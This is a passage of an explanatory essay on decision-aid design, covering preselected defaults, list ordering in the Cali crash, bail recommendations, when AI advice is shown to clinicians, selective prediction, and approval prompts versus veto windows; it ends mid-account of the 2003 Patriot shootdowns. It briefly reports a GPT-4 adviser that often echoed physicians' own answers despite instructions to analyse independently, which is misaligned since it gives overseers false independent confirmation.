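The consequences of a mistake differ too. A patient who goes home with too few tablets can ask for more, though this may mean a painful night and another trip, whereas a patient who gets morphine too early absorbs it before anyone can intervene. The hospitals that changed their generic and opioid defaults also did so to correct a known problem, and they measured the result. Nine of the Pennsylvania reports, by contrast, concerned defaults that no longer matched clinical practice.

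A preselected drug carries more risk than a preselected dose, because a clinician who overlooks it may give the patient a drug that nobody chose, not just a default dose of a drug that somebody did choose. Hospitals often group the usual orders for a condition into an order set, and some sets open with the medications already ticked. A specialist quoted in Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* considers this generally problematic.

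### The first item in a list

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was descending through a mountain valley towards Cali, Colombia. The controller offered the crew a different runway, which they could approach directly from the north. They accepted and had little time to prepare. Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, reconstructed what followed in its *Cali Accident Report* (1996).

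The new approach used a radio beacon called Rozo, which the crew's chart marked with the letter R. A pilot entered R in the flight management computer, which stores routes and can steer the aircraft along them. The computer listed 12 beacons with that letter, starting with the nearest. The pilot selected the first, apparently believing it was Rozo, but it was Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá about 130 miles from Cali.

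Rozo wasn't on the list. The Colombian government had assigned the letter R to both the Rozo and Romeo beacons, but the navigation database could not hold two entries with the same identifier. The supplier, Jeppesen Sanderson, had entered the beacons of larger airports first, so Romeo got the letter. Pilots could call up Rozo only by typing its full name, which the crew did not know.

When the pilot confirmed the selection, the aircraft turned left towards Bogotá while continuing to descend. It flew east for about a minute before the crew recognised the mistake and turned back towards the runway, but by then there were mountains in the way. The aircraft struck one at about 8,900 feet, and 159 of the 163 people on board died.

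The first item in a list influences choice much as a default does, though Romeo was not strictly a default, because nothing would have happened if the pilot had left the list alone. The first item takes the least reading to find, and its position implies that it is the most likely match. It usually is, since a crew preparing to land nearly always wants a nearby beacon. Aeronautica Civil calls the pilot's choice "a logical assumption". Reading the other 11 entries would not have helped, because the right beacon was not among them, and a missing option is harder to notice than a wrong one on display.

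Two reasonable rules put Romeo at the top of the list. The computer sorted beacons by distance, a simple way to predict which one the crew wants. The supplier wrote to the investigators that it had given the letter to the larger airport "to satisfy the greatest amount of users", which is the same reasoning as preselecting the most common dose. Neither rule accounted for what would happen to a crew that wanted the other beacon.

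The list was only part of the cause. Aeronautica Civil attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who prepared the approach poorly, did not abandon it when they became confused, and lost track of the terrain. It named the mismatch between charts and computer as a contributing factor. The airline required pilots to verify a new course and get the other pilot's agreement before executing it. In simulations, the map also showed a dashed line pointing east-northeast before the pilot confirmed the selection. The crew could have checked the beacon, but they were rushing and did not.

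Aeronautica Civil recommended that computer displays match the charts as closely as possible, and that airlines tell pilots about the remaining differences. With matching names, a crew in a hurry would not need to remember that R on the chart must be typed as ROZO. Software could also warn the crew when a selection leads far from the planned approach, although they might dismiss the warning.

### A recommendation that added no new prediction

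Unlike the crew at Cali, who did not know what the computer would do with the letter R, judges in Kentucky knew exactly what their recommendation meant, and it still changed their decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. Kentucky used a checklist of 12 questions to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Scores from 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An official told the judge the risk level over the phone, but not the score, and the judge decided within minutes.

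In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges require no money from defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and it left the scoring unchanged. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk", so overriding it took slightly more effort than following it.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Albright first compared defendants at low or moderate risk with those at high risk, before and after the law. Release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, from a starting level of 31%.

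The second comparison focused on the cut-off between scores of 13 and 14, because defendants on either side of it are much alike. Before the law, being rated moderate rather than high risk already raised the chance of lenient bail by 6.5 percentage points, partly because the label changed. After the law, it raised the chance by 12.7 points. The difference of 6.2 points is an estimate of the recommendation's added effect, which is large compared with the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who received lenient bail.

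But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have responded to a prediction they had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, based on the jump between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Allowing for the rest reduces the effect at the cut-off to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is still an increase of roughly 30 to 40%.

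Another check covered people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge can easily see without a checklist that they are low risk, yet the use of lenient bail rose by about 15 points for them too.

Albright thinks the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges, because the legislature would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Albright contrasts it with a theory in which recommendations only convey predictions, and evidence against that theory supports any other reason for following a recommendation. Judges may have taken the recommendation as advice about what the law now considered right, or they may have wanted to avoid giving a reason.

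The study also shows how much the choice of cut-off matters. About 90% of cases fell below the cut-off of 14, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4. Both cut-offs are compatible with the same predictions, so choosing between them means judging which mistakes matter more. Judges may weigh these mistakes differently from legislators. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that people can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but they can't see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

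The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. An earlier version of the study compared Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk, who had received lenient bail at similar rates before the law took effect. Afterwards, white defendants received it about ten percentage points more often than Black defendants. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores.

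Most of this gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less for everyone. When the analysis let each judge respond differently, the gap shrank by about three quarters, and what remained was not statistically significant. Why those judges followed it less is unclear. They may have expected less political protection from the recommendation, but the link between following it less and seeing more Black defendants was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for whether a county was rural. An identical recommendation still produced a new disparity, which an auditor who examined only the recommendations would have missed.

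The reform also had a smaller effect on who stayed in jail than on bail. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without money bail rose 13 points in the months after the change, but a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that it had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Both can be true because many people who have to post bail manage to pay it. The recommendation saved these people money but did not affect whether they were released.

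### Requiring a choice

If no option should be the default, a designer can require the person to choose. The best-known study of this, *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009), examined a large American financial company that had required new employees to state on a form within 30 days whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Late in 1997 the company moved enrolment to a telephone line, and from then on, employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

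The company had made the change for administrative convenience, so the researchers could compare similar employees hired in the same months of 1997 and 1998. Three months after joining, 69% of those who had to choose were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who had to phone. The gap narrowed to 17 points after two years and to 5 points after three and a half. The employees who had to phone took 30 months to reach the enrolment rate that those who had to choose had reached in three months.

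There was little sign that the deadline pushed people into careless decisions. Employees who had to choose picked savings rates close to those that similar employees under the telephone system had after 30 months, and their rates were closer to what their age, pay and other characteristics would predict. The company changed several other features of the plan at the same time, and Carroll and colleagues argue that those changes made joining more attractive. If so, the comparison understates the effect. They could not separate the effect of requiring a choice from that of replacing paper with a telephone.

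Carroll and colleagues also modeled when requiring a choice is best. An employee starts at the default savings rate, and switching to a better one takes time and effort, more in some weeks than in others. Waiting for a quiet week can be sensible, but someone who gives too much weight to the present may keep postponing the switch and lose savings each time. Requiring a choice ends the delay, though the employee may have to choose in a busy week.

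In Carroll and colleagues' model, requiring a choice is best when people are strongly inclined to procrastinate and their ideal savings rates differ widely. A default is better when most people have the same ideal rate and the default matches it. A default is also better when people have limited financial knowledge, because requiring a choice makes them struggle with a decision they may not be qualified to make. Carroll and colleagues therefore think required choice is better suited to deciding how much to save than to deciding which funds to buy.

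Procrastination matters less for most decision aids, since a clinician can't put off an antibiotic order for months. The other conditions still apply well. An empty field makes sense if the right answer varies a lot between cases and the person knows something important that the software doesn't. One example is the side of the body for an operation. Neither side is much more common, the wrong one can be disastrous, and the surgeon can enter the right one with a single click.

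The main reason to preselect some fields is to save effort. A clinician who has to fill in 40 fields for each admission will probably answer many of them by habit and have less attention left for the few that need thought. A hospital can reduce this effort by preselecting routine values, such as the units for a laboratory test, and leaving blank only the fields whose answers differ between patients. The software can still give advice on a blank field, although the timing of that advice has its own effects.

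An empty field also has to stay empty until the person fills it. The pension form had a default that the company didn't advertise, because anyone who failed to return the form stayed out of the plan. Only about 5% failed to return it, and the personnel department sent reminders. The 16 Pennsylvania reports in which the system filled in missing information are more worrying, because the record showed a value that the clinician hadn't chosen. If a choice is required, the software should block the order until the person makes one.

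### Faults to look for

A default that was right when someone set it can become wrong later, and the people who rely on it may be the last to notice. The table lists four common faults, each with a sign that an auditor could look for.

| Fault | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The value is stale | The dose rests on last week's kidney result, or on an old guideline | The value is older than the newest result or guideline, or overrides rise after one appears |
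| The value comes from another case | The software copies the previous order, or an adult dose into a child's record | Patients who differ in weight, age or kidney function get the same value |
| The default serves the vendor | The form preselects a product that earns the seller more | People who change it mostly switch to something cheaper, and nobody can give a clinical reason for it |
| Nobody owns the default | The value came with the software, or the person who set it has left | The records contain no name, reason or review date |

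Vendors have reasons to steer decisions. In 2020 Practice Fusion, an American supplier of health records software, agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking payments from an opioid company to build alerts that would influence doctors' prescribing. A company that could sell such alerts could presumably also have sold a preselected drug, which would have been less conspicuous.

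Responsibility can also go unassigned when two organisations each follow their own rules. The letter R on the Cali chart met the requirements of the civil aviation authorities, while the R in the computer followed an industry standard for databases. Jeppesen Sanderson supplied both the chart and the data, yet nobody was responsible for ensuring that a pilot who typed what the chart showed would get the beacon on the chart.

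A default can have these faults even if people rarely override it. Varying the default, as the emergency departments did with opioid tablets, is more informative than counting overrides because it shows how closely decisions follow the default. If they follow it closely, whoever sets the default should be able to explain why they chose it.

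## Deciding when the machine's answer appears

If the dose field starts empty, designers still have to decide whether and when the form shows the dose the software has calculated. The form could show it beside the field immediately, show it only when the clinician clicks a button, wait until the clinician has entered their own dose, or show it for some patients and not others. An aid uses machine-first order if it shows its answer before the person has recorded a judgment, and person-first order if it shows its answer afterwards.

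### Making people think first

Doctors used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty diagnoses before anyone tried the same thing with AI. Such devices are usually called cognitive forcing functions, because they make a person reason at the moment of deciding. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested three of them on AI advice with about 200 people. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they recruited the participants through the crowdworking platform Mechanical Turk.

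Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in three out of four meals. In some versions its suggestion appeared at once, with an explanation. In others, participants had to choose an ingredient before they saw the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient.

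| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion shown after a choice, a click or a wait | 57% | 27% |

The forcing functions more than tripled accuracy on the meals where the AI was wrong, though people without any AI did better still. Overall accuracy hardly moved, so people must have lost something on the meals where the AI was right. The figures imply that they got about 72% of those meals right when the suggestion appeared at once and about 67% with a forcing function. In general, making people think first raises accuracy only if

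(1 − a) × gain when the aid is wrong > a × loss when the aid is right

where *a* is the aid's accuracy. With a gain of 19 points and a loss of 5, the two sides balance when the aid is right about 79% of the time. The loss is a rough estimate, but the formula explains much of the disagreement among later trials, which used aids of very different quality.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second wait.

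Participants rated the designs with forcing functions as more complex, and across all the designs, they handled wrong advice best with the ones they liked and trusted least. Communications of the ACM links this to Louise David and colleagues' analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort in a wide range of tasks. A clinician who resents having to enter a dose first can type any number to make the software's dose appear, and the form will record that number as an independent judgment.

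### When the AI knows more than the clinician

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians. Each physician had one hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up to compare its own analysis with the physician's and comment on the differences. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 first wrote their answers using ordinary references, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. Graders scored the answers without knowing where they came from.

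Physicians who saw the AI first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second averaged 82%. Without AI, the average was 75%, but this figure came from the first answers of the 43 physicians who later revised them, so part of their improvement may be due to a second look at the case. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points.

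The order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of an answer that a physician would act on. The AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on these (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), most likely because the AI was good at these cases. It averaged 87% alone, so almost any shift towards its answers would have raised the physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI's answer is more persuasive when physicians see it before they have finished thinking. In the other group, scores for the same decisions rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

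The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so their result is good evidence about order when the AI is usually right, but little evidence about what happens when it is wrong.

Another possible reason is that the AI's second opinion was less independent than it looked. Physicians in that group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering those answers, but a sample of 58 cases suggests that it often failed to do so. When the AI had the physician's answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% in the other group, where it had only the case. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

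A physician who has missed a diagnosis needs an adviser who hasn't seen the physician's list of diagnoses, and agreement from one who has seen it is poor confirmation. A fairly simple remedy is for the software to analyse the case and store its answer before the physician types anything, then display it only after the physician has entered the list.

Cases also took longer in person-first order, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631 for machine-first, though this difference could be due to chance. After Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the person-first average rose to 723 seconds. The difference was then statistically significant, at about a minute and a half on a ten-minute case.

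### More deference, the same accuracy

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this extra effort by having everyone decide twice. Each of 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians saw 12 photographs of skin conditions. In the person-first groups, participants decided alone and then again with the AI's answer. In the machine-first groups, they decided with the AI's answer and then again after it disappeared. Members of the public only had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole, and the AI was right on ten of their 12 images. Physicians had to name the condition, and their AI was right about 79% of the time.

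The order made no significant difference to accuracy in either population by the second decision, but it appeared to affect deference. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. Showing the machine's answer first raised the share of deferential participants by about eight percentage points among the public, which was not significant after adjustment, and by 19 points among physicians who also read an explanation written by a language model.

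*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the Columbia biomedical informatics department where the study's lead author works, goes further and states that doctors' ability to catch the AI's errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The accuracy results don't show this, and the measure of deference is crude. Each physician saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI but got those images wrong would still count as deferential, and unaided physicians put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. That low baseline also makes it hard to judge the finding that wrong advice barely hurt the physicians' accuracy, which had little room to fall.

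The study is more informative about who defers. Among the public, deferential participants had been right 65.8% of the time before they saw any advice, compared with 72.5% for the rest. People with weaker judgment have the most to gain from a good aid but are the least likely to notice when it fails. Showing the machine's answer first increases both the potential gain and the risk of missing a failure.

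### Committing first to a failing aid

If thinking first protects people from bad advice, the protection should be clearest when an aid breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and was wrong for all of the last ten. Half the participants saw the advice before listening, while the others recorded an answer first and could change it after seeing the advice.

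Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the group that committed to an answer before seeing the AI's was right 52% of the time, and the group that saw the AI's answer first was right 65% of the time. A gap that wide between two groups of 24 would arise by chance nearly one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that committing first reduced accuracy. But there is little sign that it had the expected benefit.

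The person-first group's initial answers stayed about as accurate as before while the AI got worse. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so its answer differed from a participant's only when the participant was right. Everyone who changed an answer to match the AI's therefore gave up a correct answer that they had reached independently, as the procedure required.

This may have been a reasonable response to what they had been told. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, and that the physician's errors and the AI's are unrelated. When they disagree on a question with two possible answers, one of them must be right. The chance that it is the AI is

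a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h]

where *h* is the physician's accuracy. The table applies this to the advertised accuracy and to the four blocks.

| The AI's accuracy | How often the two disagree | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (advertised) | 22% | 86% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% |
| 60% | 44% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0% | 80% | 0% |

A physician who believed the advertised figure should have deferred to the AI in six out of seven disagreements. By the second block, deferring was usually a mistake, but participants received no feedback on which answers were right. Their confidence in their own first answers fell although their accuracy had not, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned the AI's declining reliability unprompted. Committing to an answer first lets people compare it with the machine's, but doesn't show them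 which one to believe.

The middle column suggests that those first answers would be better used to detect AI malfunctions. Under the same assumptions, disagreements would have risen from about a quarter of recordings to four fifths. A single physician may attribute this to a run of hard cases or a bad day. A hospital that stored first answers from all its physicians could notice the rise and investigate the AI, but it would have no such answers to compare if physicians saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers should monitor for malfunctions at scale instead of leaving the task to doctors under time pressure.

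### Answers on request

A button lets people ask for help when they need it and otherwise work undisturbed. This works well only if they can tell when they need help.

*Is it auto or manual?* suggests that people often can't judge when to consult an algorithm. In its two experiments, participants judged the motion of dots on a screen. In the first, they could ask an algorithm for a recommendation. Alone, they were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and 55% on hard ones, so an algorithm that was right 70% or 80% of the time was worth consulting only on the hard ones. Yet participants with the 80% algorithm asked for advice on easy displays more often than those with the 70% algorithm. In the second experiment, the recommendation loaded by itself after a delay. When the delay was shorter, participants more often looked at the recommendation but disagreed with it. Response times suggested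 that some participants quickly agreed with the recommendation, while others worked to combine it with what they had seen.

People may also stop asking for the machine's answer. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that emergency doctors clicked on an accurate AI less as their shifts went on, which is probably when they needed it more.

Choosing to consult an AI doesn't protect people from its mistakes either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, along with conventional references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six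 recommendations.

Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the flawed recommendations lowered scores only in the three cases they concerned, they lowered them by about 28 points in those cases. The trial had no group without AI and none that received the advice unasked, so it can't show whether letting physicians choose to see the advice reduced the harm.

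Wrong information from any source might have done the same harm. The trial can't rule this out, because nobody received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. When the Greek teachers graded an exercise that already had a mark on it, a colleague's wrong mark influenced them nearly as much as an AI's. So the harm may have little to do with AI. That would weaken the case for training people about AI in particular, but wrong diagnoses would still harm patients, and physicians would still need some sign of which recommendations to doubt.

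*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green accuracy rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

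The gain is encouraging, especially since a coloured light takes almost no time to read. But the rating averaged three ratings from other language models, and other models may easily spot an error that a researcher plants in one model's answer. When a model makes a mistake of its own, models with similar training may share it, and the light would then be green. The trial also can't separate the effect of the lights from the effect of the benchmark figure.

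### Withholding some answers

A more drastic approach, which engineers call selective prediction, is to hide the answers that are likely to be wrong. They have mostly evaluated it in simulations, which assume that when the AI withholds its answer, people decide as they would have without an AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians, who worked from written cases of real hospital patients with severe difficulty breathing. Each patient might have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none, and each condition has its own treatment. The AI scored the likelihood of each condition separately. With selective prediction, the clinician might see scores for two conditions and, for the third, a message that "the model defers to you".

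The table covers only the predictions the system marked for withholding, nearly all of which were wrong. It shows missed treatments as a share of the treatments patients needed, and unnecessary treatments as a share of those they did not need.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
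| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong predictions had lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered five. The whole recovery came from a drop in unnecessary treatments, to about the level without AI. Clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that for these patients undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment. A hospital that measured only accuracy would see a partial success and overlook the continued undertreatment.

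Clinicians apparently took the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with scores came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision aid in practice and by two points among those who had. Familiarity may help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and more older clinicians.

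A real system would probably do worse. The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction and very few right ones. Working software has to rely on its own estimates of uncertainty, so it will show some wrong predictions that it rated as confident. It might be safer to hide all three scores whenever one is doubtful, so that no gap stands out. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation study in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and withholding did reduce the harm from wrong advice. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods in medicine.

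### Comments after the person has acted

A critiquing system follows the person's work and comments only when a step looks wrong. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested one with blood bank technologists, who must identify the antibodies in a patient's blood so that a transfusion does not cause a reaction. Across four cases, technologists with the critiquing system misdiagnosed significantly less often than those without decision support.

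That comparison shows that the computer helped, but not that criticism is the best form of help. Guerlain, Smith and Obradovich (2020) describe a pilot study that tests this more directly. Thirty-two technologists used either the critiquing design or one in which the computer completed parts of the analysis on request. Errors were 29% higher with the second design. This is a relative increase from a small pilot, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But the direction agrees with the flight-planning experiment, in which pilots who built their own routes noticed things that pilots given a finished route did not.

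Critiquing resembles person-first order but has two practical advantages. The person spends time on the aid's opinion only when it differs from their own. The comments also come during the work, so the person can correct a mistake before building on it. Zewe's MIT News article on the skin study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a similar proposal in which users state a diagnosis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider.

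The drawbacks follow from the same design. A critic saves no labour because the person still does all the work. The software also needs to see the intermediate steps, which is easy when a technologist crosses out antibodies on a screen but hard when a physician reasons mentally. A technologist may take the system's silence as approval when it has no rule for the case, much as the clinicians misread a withheld score. An unjustified criticism can also lead someone to abandon a right answer, as the failing AI did with the heart sounds.

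### When the extra minute is worth it

Machine-first order makes sense when the aid is clearly better than its users and its rare errors do little harm or are easy to notice later. It is faster, and under those conditions being persuaded by the aid mostly helps the patient. The trials give less support to person-first order than its popularity among researchers would suggest. It reduced errors when the advice was wrong in the meal experiment, but none of the three medical trials found that it made final decisions more accurate.

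Still, person-first order may be worth using where the aid is weak and the person has information the aid lacks. In the earlier example of 1,000 antibiotic orders, the software gets 18 doses wrong among the 900 patients with stable kidneys and 32 among the other 100. Suppose that entering a dose first takes clinicians an extra minute per order, raises the share of errors they catch by 20 percentage points (roughly the gain in the meal experiment), and leads them to wrongly change another 1% of the correct doses.

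| | Extra time | Extra errors caught | Extra errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable kidneys | 900 minutes | 3.6 | 8.8 |
| Unstable kidneys | 100 minutes | 6.4 | 0.7 |

For stable patients, asking for the clinician's dose first would take 15 hours of clinicians' time and result in more errors. For the others, it would prevent one error for about every 17 minutes of that time, which is well worth the time if the error is an overdose. The form could show the software's dose immediately for stable patients and ask for the clinician's dose first for everyone else, provided that the software calculates its dose without using the clinician's.

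A button suits help that people can safely do without, such as a reminder of how the dosing formula works. It is a poor way to deliver a warning, because the clinician who most needs the warning may see no reason to click. Warnings are better left to a critic, which would respond only if the clinician's dose were far from the software's. Withholding the software's dose is harder to justify on present evidence. If the software has no reliable dose for a patient, the form should give the reason, such as a kidney result that is changing too quickly for the formula, so that the clinician doesn't have to guess why the dose is blank.

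## Designing approval prompts and veto windows

Designers can have an aid present a prepared action with an approval prompt, which researchers call management by consent, or a veto window, which they call management by exception. If a clinician ordering an antibiotic doesn't respond, the order goes out only with a veto window.

Much of this difference disappears when people approve without reading. If a clinician clicks "approve" out of habit, the order goes out unchecked, just as it would if a countdown had expired. The record is also more misleading, because it shows that a named clinician consented.

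### Consent and veto in experiments

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared approval prompts with veto windows in a simulation where one person supervised up to four drones. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that people performed best and understood the situation best when the drones waited for consent, but that a follow-up study found no difference. Both studies applied a single level of automation to everything the drones did, from steering to carrying out the mission, so they can't show which decisions benefited from a request for consent.

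Cummings and Mitchell tested a veto window with 12 participants, who each supervised four simulated drones that had to strike targets at set times. In the most automated of the four designs, the drones armed and fired without waiting for approval, but the operator could veto each action through a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. Operators with this design did best on several measures but also showed signs of automation bias. The other designs left arming and firing to the operator, so the experiment compared a veto with doing the work oneself, not with consent. Lorenz and colleagues made a similar comparison in their space-capsule experiment and found that people with a veto checked the aid more carefully. On this evidence, neither a veto nor doing the work oneself is clearly safer.

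Asking for consent does little good if people can't tell what they are consenting to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents, each with a different conflict. In some, the air traffic controller's instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the flight computer carried out the instruction inappropriately. The pilots could refuse the computer's proposed action, but they often didn't notice the conflict, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the conflict came from how the computer carried out the instruction, and worst when it did more than they expected.

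Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the computer and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. Suppose a clinician approves a change from 500 mg to 250 mg, and the software also shortens the course from seven days to five because the lower dose belongs to a different template. The clinician who reads "Change dose to 250 mg?" has no reason to think about the duration. A prompt that listed everything about to change would at least show them the shorter course.

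### More prompts than minutes

Suppose an AI agent sends a programmer 120 approval prompts an hour, and each takes a minute to check properly. A programmer who did nothing else could check 60 of them, so at least half would go unexamined. In general, the share a person can check is at most

minutes available / (number of prompts × minutes per check)

Few programmers will spend the whole hour on approvals, since they use an agent to get other work done. The table shows the limit for someone who spends the full hour and for someone who spends a quarter of it.

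| Requests an hour | Time to check each | Share checked in 60 minutes | Share checked in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 commands | 1 minute | 50% | 13% |
| 30 commands | 1 minute | 100% | 50% |
| 5 plans | 3 minutes | 100% | 100% |

If the programmer with 120 prompts and 15 minutes catches 80% of the dangerous commands they check and none of the others, they catch 10% of dangerous commands overall. Better training could raise the 80%, but even a perfect checker would catch only 13% overall.

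An approval prompt holds up the agent until the programmer responds, but a programmer who wants the work finished can approve the request with one click without examining it. With a veto window, unexamined actions go ahead without a click. A 30-second window is too short to review an action that takes a minute to check. Windows can also overlap. If the 30-second windows for two drones open together, an operator who needs 20 seconds to check each target can check only one in time.

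### Two shootdowns in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at those it classifies as threats. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, describes its consent and veto modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the launch, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

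During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the loss of a Tornado in the early hours of 23 March, as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The crew saw a symbol on their screen for such a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They launched, and the Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

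Before the launch, the battery had sent an electronic Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) challenge, which allied aircraft answer automatically, but it received no reply. The Royal Air Force's inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

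The crew's check relied on the lack of an IFF response, which the computer had already used as one of its criteria for classifying the Tornado as a hostile missile. The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

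The criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq was likely to use. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and not been negligent.

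After this accident, according to Hawley, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody readied a launcher. On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot.

There are two accounts of how that happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each site's report made operators at the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

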